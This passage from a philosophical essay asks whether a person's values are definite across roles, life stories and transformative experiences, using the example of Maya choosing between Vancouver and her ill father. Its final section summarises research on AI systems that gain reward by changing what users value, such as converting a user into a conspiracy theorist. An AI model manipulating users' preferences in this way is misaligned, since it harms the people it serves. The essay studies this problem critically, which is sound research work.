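| China | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The Japanese students changed most from role to role, but their if–then profiles (their patterns of change across roles) were as stable as the Americans'. In the United States and Malaysia, students' ratings in two different roles agreed as closely as their ratings in one role a month apart. Roles may still have made a difference there, because students rated the different roles in a single sitting, and sharing the same mood and memories makes answers more alike.

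The profiles are only moderately stable, though some of the instability must be error because each profile rests on five scores. They also describe how students see themselves, and they cover traits rather than values. The only comparable figure for values in roles is the 0.49 from Daniel's study of 48 adolescents, so the claim that people have steady if–then profiles of values is plausible but has had little testing.

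If people do have such profiles, there can be facts about what they value even though their values depend on context. The depth of a harbor changes with the hour, but there is still a fact about how deep it is at noon. Likewise, there can be a fact about what Maya values as an engineer and another about what she values as a daughter. An assistant could learn both, and use the first to schedule her site visits and the second to keep her Sundays free.

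A defender of the latent-value view could reply that the Italians may have valued self-discipline equally in every role but found it less relevant to friendship. On that description they have one set of values, and the role determines which of them apply. Both descriptions predict the same behavior in each role, so for everyday purposes they are equivalent. They differ when two roles apply to the same decision, because a person with one set of values should have some way of weighing the values relevant to each role against each other.

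### When two roles apply at once

Maya's profile has one entry for her values at work and another for her values in her family. On Friday both apply and support opposite replies, so even perfect knowledge of her values in each role would not be enough to write her reply.

There may be a third entry for cases where the two roles conflict. Suppose her father's hospital appointments have clashed with site inspections a dozen times over the years, and she has gone to the hospital eleven times. That is good evidence that she ranks the roles consistently, at least for conflicts of that size. It is weaker evidence about Vancouver, because missing an inspection sets her back a day, while turning down the job may mean giving up a career. Precedents are also scarce, because someone with five roles has ten pairs of roles that could conflict, and the largest conflicts may be too rare to show a pattern.

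Alternatively, Maya may settle conflicts in a regular way that reveals little about what she values. If LeBoeuf and colleagues are right, she might favor whichever role she has just been thinking about. An observer could then correctly predict what she would choose at her desk on Friday and what she would choose after a call from her father, and still not know which role matters more to her.

People seem to be happier with a choice when they evaluate it in the role in which they made it, so one might try to break the tie by asking which role she will be in when she lives with the result. But the choice affects which role that will be. In Vancouver she would spend most of her days as an engineer, and in Leeds she would see her father every week, so either choice could look right to her in the role it led to.

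Her role at work may also reflect pressure. Ramarajan and Reid (2013) describe how employers press people to bring their lives outside work into the job or to keep them out, and how people may assent to this pressure, comply with it, resist it or invert it. If Maya never mentions her father at the office because her colleagues treat family as an excuse, her Tuesday ranking may be compliance. That would be a reason to discount it, and there might be a similar reason to discount her Sunday ranking if her father makes her feel guilty. Even without these pressures, the two rankings might still conflict.

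Conflicted people often put off deciding. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) reports an experiment in which people could choose between two bets or pay a dollar to see another. When one bet was plainly better, 40% paid, compared with 64% when one bet offered a better chance and the other a bigger prize, even though the bet most people had accepted in the first case was still available. Maya might similarly ask the firm for another week. If the firm refuses and she lets the deadline pass, she will stay in Leeds without ever having ranked it first, so her staying would not show that she chose her father over her work.

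The evidence therefore supports the context-indexed view for decisions within a single role, where the view gives an assistant something definite to follow. For decisions that fall under several roles, the view also needs a stable ranking of the roles. Some people surely have one, such as a doctor who has always left family meals when the hospital calls, and some may acquire one by fitting their roles into a single story about their lives. But Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that everyone must have such a ranking, and neither the surveys nor the experiments tested for one. If Maya has none, her values as an engineer and as a daughter can both be definite while there is no fact about whether she values Vancouver more than Leeds.

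## Life stories as a source of unity in a person's values

Maya could connect her two roles by telling how one grew out of the other. Suppose that when she was nine her father took her to see the Humber Bridge, and she has wanted to build things ever since. If her work and her care for him belong to one story, the story might show which should take priority now. Several philosophers and psychologists think that stories like this give a life its unity.

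Galen Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, distinguishes two claims that these writers often treat as one. The psychological claim is that people normally experience their lives as a story, or at least as a collection of stories. The ethical claim is that they ought to, because a person needs such a story to live well or to be fully a person. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Sartre, for example, thought that people turn their lives into stories and deceive themselves by doing so. If the psychological claim is true, an observer who wants to know what Maya values can ask for her story. If only the ethical claim is true, she may not have a story yet, but she has a reason to work one out before Friday.

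### How a story could settle the conflict

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can understand even a simple action without its history. A man digging in his garden may be exercising, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and an observer has to know the longer story to tell which. MacIntyre thought the same of whole lives, and Mela (2025) traces the idea into his later work. For MacIntyre, a life has the unity of a quest for the good, and to ask what is good for me is to ask how best to live out that unity and complete it.

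MacIntyre described the good life as a life spent looking for the good life. This sounds circular, but he thought people learn what they are seeking through the difficulties they meet along the way, unlike a gold prospector, who knows from the start. Maya would therefore ask which choice carries on what she has learned from her life so far, rather than search for a ranking she already has. She might also ask whether looking after her father has shown her something about living well that building a bigger bridge would not. The problem is that she could continue a quest in either city.

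Charles Taylor starts from strong evaluation, his term for judging desires by their worth as well as their strength. Part of Maya's wish to go may be a wish to outdo a former classmate. If she thinks this petty, it should count for little however strongly she feels it. Taylor holds that people cannot help placing themselves in relation to what they think good. He thinks that to know where they stand, they have to understand their lives as an unfolding story of where they have come from and where they are heading. On this view, Maya would settle the conflict by working out which choice keeps her moving towards what she thinks most worthwhile.

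Taylor also discussed a case very like Maya's, Sartre's example of a wartime student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Sartre concluded that no doctrine could decide for the student, so he simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the student has a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If choosing gave them their force, he could escape the dilemma by choosing that his mother didn't matter. This seems right, and it limits what any story could do for Maya. At most, the story could settle the order of her concerns for her father and her work, because she can't choose whether they matter.

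In her 1990s book *The Constitution of Selves*, Marya Schechtman separates two questions about personal identity. The first is whether someone is the same person as someone at an earlier time. The second, which she calls the characterization question, is which beliefs, values and desires are truly a person's own. Metapsychology's review of the book summarizes her answer to the second: people make themselves who they are by organizing their experience according to an implicit narrative. They must be able to put this narrative into words where necessary, and it must fit the facts.

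The second constraint would require Maya to change her story if she says she must stay because nobody else can look after her father, since her brother lives on his street. The first constraint is more doubtful. Schechtman writes that the parts of a story a person cannot articulate are "only partially his". If Maya can explain the salary and the bridges but not why the thought of leaving upsets her, the upset would count as less fully hers. The women who chose posters after writing down their reasons give us a reason to doubt this, since what they found easy to say was a poor guide to what they went on liking.

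Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the work of interpreting it. Plantikow argues that Schechtman therefore wrongly denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. Maya also has to interpret reality. Her father plainly has Parkinson's disease, but whether he needs her to live nearby depends partly on how she reads him.

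### Making the story true

The philosopher David Velleman gives the most detailed account of how telling a story could change what a person does. His paper *The Self as Narrator* starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that the self is a fictional character in an autobiography that the brain composes. Dennett imagines a robot that produces a running story about someone named Gilbert. If somebody locks the robot in a closet, Gilbert gets locked in a closet in the story.

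Velleman points out that a robot this clever could also keep its story accurate by making its actions fit the story, saying that it is going to the library and then going. Suppose one routine is sending it to the supply closet for batteries and another, about equally strong, is sending it to the library for a book. Its tendency to do what it has said it will do is then enough to decide between them, so whichever destination it names, its statement will turn out to be true. Velleman thinks people do this constantly, as when someone's hand hovers over a dish of candy and they say, "No, I won't." What they say about themselves is invented, but it isn't false, because saying it helps to bring it about.

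On this account, Maya could settle the matter on Thursday by telling her friend, "I'm going to Vancouver." She should choose whichever sentence makes more sense as the next step, given her motives and circumstances. If neither does, she should fill in more detail until one does. Velleman goes further and holds that acting for reasons *is* doing what would make sense in this way.

Velleman also thinks that if one motive is much stronger than another, a person can't change the outcome by announcing that they will act on the weaker one, as Daniel would find if he said outside the pub that he had quit. He classes such failures as weakness of will. He thinks people tell many small, unconnected stories, about a meal or a phone call, rather than a single life story. In his view, something other than these stories makes someone the same person over the decades. So he explains how Maya could act as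 one agent on Friday, but not how her values over a lifetime could form one ranking.

The psychological evidence for Velleman's mechanism is uneven. He cites a 1987 experiment in which people who had predicted that they would vote did so at a higher rate than average. A larger test of the same idea in 2003, by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich, found no effect on turnout. Velleman calls the research indirect support, because most of it comes from experiments that put people under unusual pressure. People almost certainly talk themselves into things sometimes, but it is unknown how often this decides a choice as large as a move abroad.

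### People who don't live in a story

Strawson thinks both claims are false. He distinguishes two ways of experiencing oneself in time. Diachronic people naturally feel that the self they now are was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people don't, although they know that the same human being was there. Strawson counts himself as Episodic. He can remember falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now.

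Strawson thinks that seeing one's life as a narrative requires being Diachronic and also tending to look for form in that life, and probably to fit it to some familiar kind of story. A Diachronic person might lack this tendency. They might feel present throughout a chaotic life and have no interest in finding a pattern in it.

Strawson's most important claim for Maya is that people can have steady values without any of this. The novelist John Updike had a powerful memory and a consistent character, yet always felt that he was just beginning. The Earl of Shaftesbury didn't mind being "twenty successive selfs" as long as he kept his outlook. Montaigne, who complained of a dreadful memory, judged himself better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson compares such people to musicians, who play better because of past practice without recalling it. Years of Sundays may have made Maya dependably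 good to her father, even if she has never thought about the shape of her life.

Strawson adds that telling stories about oneself usually does harm. He argues that each conscious recall alters a memory, so the more people narrate their lives, the further they are likely to drift from the truth. But a memory can change without becoming less accurate, and he allows elsewhere that people can tell stories about themselves without falsifying anything. He also doesn't say how many people are Episodic. His evidence is himself, his friends and a list of writers. This shows that not everyone is Narrative, but it doesn't show whether most people are.

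Lukić (2024) replies that nearly everyone needs a narrative self and that Strawson has found, at most, a very small number of exceptions. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) argue that the case of Elyn Saks, a law professor who has written about her schizophrenia, shows what truly episodic experience is like. If so, it is frightening and disabling, and not a good way to live. But at her most ill, Saks had lost far more than an interest in her own life story. Updike was not in that condition, and Strawson's Episodics can make plans and keep promises. Mackenzie and Poltera themselves find Schechtman's constraints too restrictive.

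Other defenders weaken the claim by saying that the narrative can be implicit, so that even Strawson has one. He calls this a standoff. The weaker claim may well be true, but it is less useful, because a story that Maya isn't aware of telling can't help her decide. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, agrees that many claims about narrative and the self are overstated, and says he has no trouble identifying with the Episodic person.

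### What researchers score in a life story

Psychologists can study these stories without deciding who is right. Dan McAdams, at Northwestern University, developed an interview in which people divide their lives into chapters and then describe key scenes, such as a high point, a low point, a turning point and their earliest memory. They also talk about their beliefs and what they expect to come next. Köber, Schmiedek and Habermas (2015) explain that McAdams sees people at their most developed as authors who bring their traits, goals, values and experiences together in one meaningful story.

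Coders then score the transcripts for themes such as agency, communion and redemption. Agency is how much the tellers influence what happens to them, and communion is how much the story is about love, friendship and care. Redemption is a bad event leading to something good. Maya would score for it if she said that her father's diagnosis was terrible but had made them honest with each other. Coders can also score short texts. In *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being*, a nine-year study of 157 people with an average age of about 56, they rated agency and communion in 1,211 yearly accounts of the writers' greatest challenge.

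McAdams and McLean report in *Narrative Identity* that people whose life stories feature redemption and agency tend to have better mental health and greater maturity. Adler and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field in *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* and concluded that measures of life stories help predict current and later well-being, even after accounting for personality traits and other measures. The evidence was strongest for a story's themes and emotions and for the meaning people drew from events, and weaker for structural features such as coherence.

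This is awkward for the philosophers, because coherence is the feature they rely on. The other findings don't help Maya much either. People may tell more hopeful stories because they are already recovering. And even if a redemptive story does make people happier, it can still misdescribe what they value.

### Telling the same life again

If a life story holds a person's values together, it should not change completely between tellings. McAdams and colleagues (2006), in *Continuity and Change in the Life Story*, asked college students to write about ten key scenes from their lives, and asked again three months and three years later. The students repeated only 22.5% of the events after three months and 17.2% after three years. Yet the emotional tone and complexity of their accounts showed substantial continuity, and the themes of agency and personal growth showed moderate continuity. So people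 seem to keep their way of telling a life story longer than they keep the events in it. But the themes closest to values lasted less well than tone, and tone may reflect little more than a cheerful or gloomy temperament.

Asking people for their whole life story gives more stable results. Köber and Habermas (2017), in *How stable is the personal past*, followed 164 Germans for up to eight years. At each meeting, participants wrote their seven most important memories on cards, then spent about 15 minutes telling their life story in a way that explained how they had become who they were. The researchers divided the stories into segments and checked how many came up again. The table compares the 2007 and 2011 tellings.

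| Approximate age at the second telling | Important memories repeated after four years | Life-story segments repeated after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16% | 27% |
| 20 | 25% | 34% |
| 24 | 29% | 41% |
| 28 | 34% | 58% |
| 44 | 36% | 60% |
| 69 | 45% | 63% |

The rise with age is partly arithmetic, because four years is a quarter of a 16-year-old's life but a smaller share of an older person's, and both have 15 minutes to tell their story. The increase remained after Köber and Habermas corrected for this, though the stability of whole life stories leveled off in middle age. The figures for adults also understate how stable their stories are. In an earlier part of the study, 20-year-olds repeated only 60% of their segments after two weeks, when almost nothing in their lives could have changed, so roughly 40% of a young adult's story varies between tellings anyway.

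A memory that someone leaves out may still matter to them. One participant, whom the researchers call Benjamin, chose karate as one of his seven most important memories in 2003 and 2007 but not in 2011, though he still talked about it when he told his life story that year. *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time* (2020), which covers 145 people over four years, reports that they were more likely to drop recent memories than old ones, and no more likely to drop unpleasant ones than pleasant ones. That counts against the suspicion that people simply edit their life stories to look better.

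The most stable segments, however, were about events that everyone in a society expects, such as starting school, marrying or having a child. After correction for age, participants repeated about 65% of these and 52% of the others. Camia and Bohn treat such expected sequences as master narratives that a culture supplies. Two people who had learned the same outline could therefore tell equally stable stories while caring about quite different things. Repeated interviews give modest support to the latent-value view of lasting themes, but no evidence of how a person would rank two concerns that both appear in the story every time.

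### Two stories for one life

Suppose Maya turned down a job in Rotterdam when her father first became ill. She was miserable for a month. Since then she has gone to eleven of his twelve hospital appointments.

She can tell this as the story of an engineer. Her father showed her a bridge because he wanted her to have a larger life than his. She gave up Rotterdam out of fear, got used to the loss, and has been making up for it by working hard at the hospital. Vancouver is her second chance. Or she can tell it as the story of a daughter. What she loved at nine was a day out with him. Rotterdam was a disappointment that passed, and the eleven appointments show what she does when something matters. She has been choosing to stay all along.

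The two stories contain the same events, and either could describe a quest in MacIntyre's sense. Both meet Schechtman's constraints, since Maya can tell them fluently and they disagree only about how to interpret the events. Velleman would have her add detail until one continuation makes more sense, but the next detail may fit both stories, or the outcome may depend on the order in which she happens to remember things.

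Taylor offers more help, because he thinks one interpretation can prove better than another if adopting it corrects a mistake or clears up a confusion. If Maya remembers that month clearly and realizes she was relieved to have an excuse, she has grounds to drop the first story. But this kind of reasoning assesses a change after someone has lived through it, and Maya hasn't yet lived in Vancouver. Camp's *Stories and Selves* raises the related problem that events in a story get their meaning from what they contribute to the ending. Rotterdam is a missed chance if Maya ends up building bridges abroad and a lucky escape if she is glad to have stayed. She can't learn the ending from the story, because she is still trying to decide it.

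None of this proves that there is no fact about what Maya values more. Two accounts of a murder can fit all the evidence even though only one is true. But a murder has a culprit whatever anyone says about it, whereas it is disputed whether Maya has a ranking independent of her stories. Coherence can rule out some stories, such as one in which she never cared about her father, but it can't show that any remaining story describes a ranking that already existed.

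### A decision, not a report

If Maya adopts the engineer's story and accepts the job, she has probably made a ranking by telling it, and to that extent the construction view is right. But her ranking need not be as arbitrary as a price that depends on the last two digits of someone's social security number, because the story draws on concerns she already had, while the digits would have no bearing on Vancouver. Taylor held that people partly reshape such concerns by putting them into words, but that the words can still be more or less faithful to them.

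Telling a story can settle what Maya values only when her existing concerns support the options about equally. Ruth Chang thinks people can give themselves a reason in such cases by committing to one option. A story in which Maya leaves engineering to become a dancer would settle nothing, because nothing else about her supports it. This limit is a reply to the objection that if telling a story is enough to settle what she values, then either story would do, and she has nothing to get right.

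I think this is a legitimate way for her to settle her values, provided that she treats the result as a decision. She is entitled to commit to being someone who takes the big job, but "I've always been someone who takes the big job" is a claim about the past, and Rotterdam counts against it. People easily slip from the commitment to the claim, as they do when they explain choices they never made. An assistant that learned of her decision on Friday could rely on it from then on, but should not treat it as evidence of what she wanted in 2019.

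Commitments of this kind can also go wrong. Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky's example of an intelligent student who defines himself as a poor speller and resists every lesson because spelling well would be out of character. Maya might likewise tell herself for years that she is the daughter who stayed, and turn down things she would have loved. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, suggests that intending something is like telling a later self a story in which the self who acts is a character. If so, Maya's later self is the audience for her story and need not believe it.

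It also matters who else helps write the story. Dennett described the patient known as Sybil, famous for her many personalities, as a kind of novelist who "fell in with a very ingenious questioner" and then lived out the new chapters they wrote together. If Maya's assistant drafts her reply with the phrase "as someone whose career has always come first," and she likes the sound of it, she may send it and then live up to that description.

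## Experiences that change what a person values

Maya expects three years in Vancouver to make her care more about her work and less about living near her family. If she is right, some of her values will have changed by the time she is living with the decision she makes on Friday. An assistant could know everything about what Maya values now and still not know whether to serve those values or her later ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people cannot make some choices of this kind rationally, at least not in the way they usually try to.

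### Paul's argument about having a child

Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes someone in two ways. It teaches them something they could learn only by having the experience, and it changes what they care about most or how they define themselves. Tasting Vegemite does the first but hardly ever the second. Having a first child usually does both. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, imagines a couple who are healthy, financially secure and free to choose. They decide as parenting guides advise, by picturing life with a child and life without one. Paul argues that this method fails:

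1. To choose rationally, people must be able to give the possible outcomes at least rough values.
2. The couple are choosing by what it would be like for them to have a child, so the value of that outcome depends mostly on what the experience is like.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
4. So the couple can't give the outcome even a rough value, and on this basis it is not rational for them to have a child or to remain childless.

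Paul supports step 3 with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every scientific fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves it, she doesn't know what red looks like, or whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks that people without children are in the same position. They might guess correctly how they would feel as parents, but they have no good grounds for the guess.

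Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules also require assigning values to the outcomes. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "disgusting" as a possible outcome without knowing how disgusting it would be.

The argument covers only people who choose by imagining how the new life will feel. A farmer who wanted children to help with the harvest didn't need to know what fatherhood was like. Paul also thinks the argument applies well beyond parenthood, and *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) includes emigrating to a new country among the choices that can be transformative.

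### Big decisions and small steps

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, reaches a similar conclusion from the change in values alone. It considers decisions that a person knows will transform their beliefs and desires and can't be undone. On the standard theory, people choose rationally if they pick the option that best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs. But these decisions change a person's beliefs and desires, and so change the basis for judging what is rational. The person can't know in advance what the new basis will be, and has to choose from within "the prison of [their] present rationality base".

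A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could assess whether he chose right, and on whose behalf. He had forecast the change accurately, so more information would not have helped him.

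She suggests breaking such a decision into steps that the person can reverse. Someone offered a university post in a country they have never visited could teach there for a term, then bring their family for a year. Maya could likewise ask the firm for a six-month trial. This is good advice, and the trial would teach her some of what Paul says she can't know now. But it might also begin to change her, so when she reviewed it in the spring, she would already be judging partly by her new standards. Ullmann-Margalit describes people who drift, making a series of small decisions and seeing only afterwards that these settled the course of their lives. A run of successful trials could lead Maya to a life she would refuse if she had to decide today.

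### Evidence, discovery and aspiration

The obvious objection to Paul is that people can ask parents what having a child is like and read surveys of parents. Paul answers that other people can describe only what it was like for them, and that anyone who relied on the surveys alone would have to ignore their own feelings. The evidence she reviewed in 2015 was mixed, but much of it suggested that parents were no happier than other people and were often less satisfied. If she relied on these averages alone, a woman who had always thought that a child would make her happy would have to remain childless.

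But people don't have to choose between their feelings and the data, because a lifelong wish for children may itself be evidence about how a particular person will take to parenthood. Paul replies that nobody has the detailed evidence needed to make such a personal forecast, though better studies could weaken this reply. The philosopher Sarah Moss offers a more lasting defense of Paul, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates with made-up figures. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that her own chance is 50%. Prospective parents may not even know which of their traits affect their chances in this way.

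Other critics think that ordinary life teaches people a lot about parenthood. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have helped to raise a much younger sibling, and Nathaniel Sharadin to people who already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Paul replies to Harman that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. That is fair, but it means that whether a choice is transformative depends on who makes it. Maya would design structures in an English-speaking city, so she can foresee much of her life in Vancouver. She has much less idea what it would be like to live on another continent while her father's illness gets worse.

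The statistician Andrew Gelman also thinks that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. He reports in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) that his view has not changed in a dozen years. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that standard theories of rational choice face no special difficulty when an event after the choice transforms the person. She separates these cases from ones where the choice itself changes the person, as when someone commits to being a person who takes a big job.

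Paul proposes that people can choose rationally if they choose for the sake of discovery. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) explains that they then need to know only whether they want to find out who they will become. Maya can know this now, but she still has to weigh her curiosity against her Sundays with her father, and the proposal doesn't include a way to decide how much her curiosity should count. Staying would also teach her something, since caring for a parent through a long decline may change a person as much as emigrating does.

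Agnes Callard thinks acquiring new values can be a person's own achievement. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she discusses people who care a little about classical music, know they don't yet appreciate it properly, and set out to improve. She calls their reason for doing so proleptic, meaning that a person can act on it before fully grasping the value it concerns. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of her book on the subject, she thinks aspiring people work at acquiring a value, rather than deciding once to change and then letting the change run its course.

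This gives a good reason to respect some later values, because the earlier person was trying to acquire them. But it applies to only one of the two changes Maya expects. She hopes to become an engineer who cares about larger projects than those she has worked on so far. She isn't trying to care less about living near her family, and would regard that as a drawback of going. An assistant that encouraged the first change would be helping her do something she is trying to do, but that would not be a reason to speed up the second.

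### Weighting past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* focuses on the change in values. He thinks people can deal with not knowing their later values by assigning probabilities to them, as they would to any other uncertain fact. But even if Maya knew exactly what she would come to value, she would still have to decide how much it should count now. Pettigrew proposes that she choose somewhat as a committee might, by taking a weighted average of the utilities her past, present and future selves give each option. A utility here is a number for how much a self values an option.

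Suppose the utilities are as follows, out of 10. The future Maya in each column is the one who would exist if she chose that option.

| Self | Going to Vancouver | Staying in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Maya five years ago | 3 | 8 |
| Maya now | 5 | 7 |
| Maya in three years | 9 | 7 |

Whether Maya should stay or go depends on how much weight each of her selves gets, even if each self's scores stay the same. If only the present Maya counts, she should stay, by 7 to 5. If the present and future selves count equally, the options tie at 7, since going scores (5 + 9) / 2. With a weight of 0.4 on the present and 0.6 on the future, going wins by 7.4 to 7. But if she then moves half of the present self's weight to the Maya of five years ago, staying wins by 7.2 to 7.

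One way to set the weights would be to count every year of her life equally. Maya probably has several decades ahead of her, so her future selves would usually outweigh her present one. But then it would be rational for her to take a drug that made her delighted with whatever happened to her, since all her later selves would give their lives a 10. Another way, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, is to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. Taking the drug would then no longer be rational, but the judgment of someone who had outgrown a prejudice would also count for less, because they had changed so much.

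Maya could also choose the weights herself, but then her present self would have the final say after all, and she might choose different weights in Vancouver. A 9 from the future Maya also might not mean as much as a 9 from the present one, since people may adjust their ratings to what they are used to.

Pettigrew offers no formula that fixes the weights for everyone. If nothing about Maya fixes them either, whoever sets them is choosing a standard, and the standard-relative view is right about her ranking of the two cities. But the weights matter only where her selves disagree, and all of them may want her father to have good care.

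### How much major events change people

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combines 35 studies of how people's values change after events including education, emigration, war and economic crises. The average change was small, at 0.33 standard deviations. It was positive for all four groups of Schwartz's values, although he places some of them in opposition, so the figures probably measure the size of the change, not its direction. The studies differed so much that Pop and David think it unsafe to speak of one overall effect.

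Their results for emigration are the most relevant to Maya. Emigrants' values changed by 0.20 to 0.22 standard deviations in the three groups of values with enough data. The same groups of values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 when researchers simply measured people again after some time. This comparison doesn't support the idea that moving abroad usually transforms what people value, though it also doesn't show that emigrating keeps values steady, because the studies covered different people and periods.

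The largest effect was 0.94, for war and terrorist attacks on the values of tradition, conformity and security. It rests on only three samples, and its reported standard deviation, 5.847, is identical to the test statistic in the same row, which looks like a copying error. Pop and David give no result for a first child in their tables, presumably because they left out analyses based on fewer than two studies.

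In *Individuals’ values over the lifecycle*, Petit (2022) studied parenthood in two British groups whom researchers followed for years. He looked at the sex of the first child because parents don't normally choose it, and found that it affected how strongly they later valued security and tradition. The way parenthood changes people therefore seems to depend partly on which child they have, which supports Paul's doubts about forecasting such changes. Having had cancer was also linked to valuing security and tradition more. When these values rose, concern for other people's welfare fell by about a third as much, which Petit explains by people's wish to stay consistent with the groups they identify with.

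These group averages can miss changes that matter greatly to individuals. If half of new parents became much more ambitious and the other half became less ambitious by the same amount, the average would not change. The small average changes therefore don't refute Paul, but they suggest that a person who expects a complete transformation is probably expecting too much.

Evidence also suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some people described how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. Participants would also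 pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, that week, the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier.

One criticism is that the surveys compared people's predictions with other people's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Data from a long-running panel supported the recalled changes in personality, but there was no such check for values. Another criticism is that even a perfect forecaster would seem to underestimate change. Suppose someone rates achievement at 5, and in ten years is equally likely to rate it 4, 5 or 6. Their best single prediction is 5, which means no change, yet people like them will change by two thirds of a point on average. Some of the gap between predicted and recalled change is therefore not an error. It remains plausible that people underestimate how much they will change, but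 the surveys don't show by how much.

### When the later person cannot look back

Only some changes in values make someone seem like a different person. In a 2015 paper, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement) about how the patient had changed and whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty, kindness or loyalty contributed most to relatives' feeling that they no longer knew the patient. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for the other changes. Of the three diseases, frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior, disrupted patients' perceived identity the most.

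This suggests that Maya's family would still recognize her if Vancouver made her more ambitious, but might not if it made her callous. But relatives' impressions don't prove who someone is. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that readers were more inclined to think a man had become a different person after a brain injury if he had turned from kind to cruel than if he had turned from cruel to kind. So people who judge that someone is no longer themselves are partly judging whether the change was for the worse.

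Doctors and families face the question directly in dementia care. In 1991 the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted much the same picture again and again, and whose place in her book seemed to change at random. He thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that Margo, when well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

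Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a painting class, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He believed that Margo could no longer form critical interests but still had the ones she had formed earlier. On this view, treating her would override the only considered judgment she had made about how her life should go.

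Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should count for more. People who sign such documents often know little about what life with dementia will be like for them, much as Paul argues about parents. Many people also take life a day at a time and have no overall plan that a happy decline could spoil. And the person who will die without the antibiotics is the woman who now enjoys her painting class. Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many patients in the earlier stages can still value things, such as helping with research into the disease. If so, Dworkin's contrast between a past person with judgments and a present one with only feelings is too simple.

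Dresser earlier considered a more radical argument, that severe dementia might leave so little connection between the earlier and later person that the document would belong to someone else. The survey of relatives gives this argument limited support. If Margo has lost her memory but not her kindness, her relatives would probably see her as the same woman. That weakens one objection to following the document, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between her earlier and later wishes.

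One such conflict reached the Dutch Supreme Court. A 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease had asked in writing for euthanasia, but in the nursing home she gave mixed answers about whether she wanted to die. In 2016 her doctor put a sedative in her coffee. When she pulled back from the lethal injection, relatives held her while the doctor gave it. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that doctors may act on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The ruling did not settle which of the woman's wishes had more authority.

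In Pettigrew's terms, Dworkin gives nearly all the weight to the earlier self, and Dresser gives most of it to the present one. Margo's case is harder than Maya's because Maya will be able to say later whether she regrets her choice. Asking people later doesn't work in every case, because some changes, like Margo's, remove the ability to answer.

### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

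An AI system can gain by changing what its user values, whereas parenthood and illness don't change people in order to make them easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order a takeaway. Her first request works like a small version of Margo's document. But the assistant might also learn that soothing Alice's worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would end up truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

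Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases by extending the standard mathematical model of an AI system that chooses actions over time. The standard model scores every outcome with one fixed reward function, but theirs allows the person's reward function to change, including in response to the system's actions. A case is normatively ambiguous if no way for the system to behave is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

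In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him three in a row gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective.

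They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
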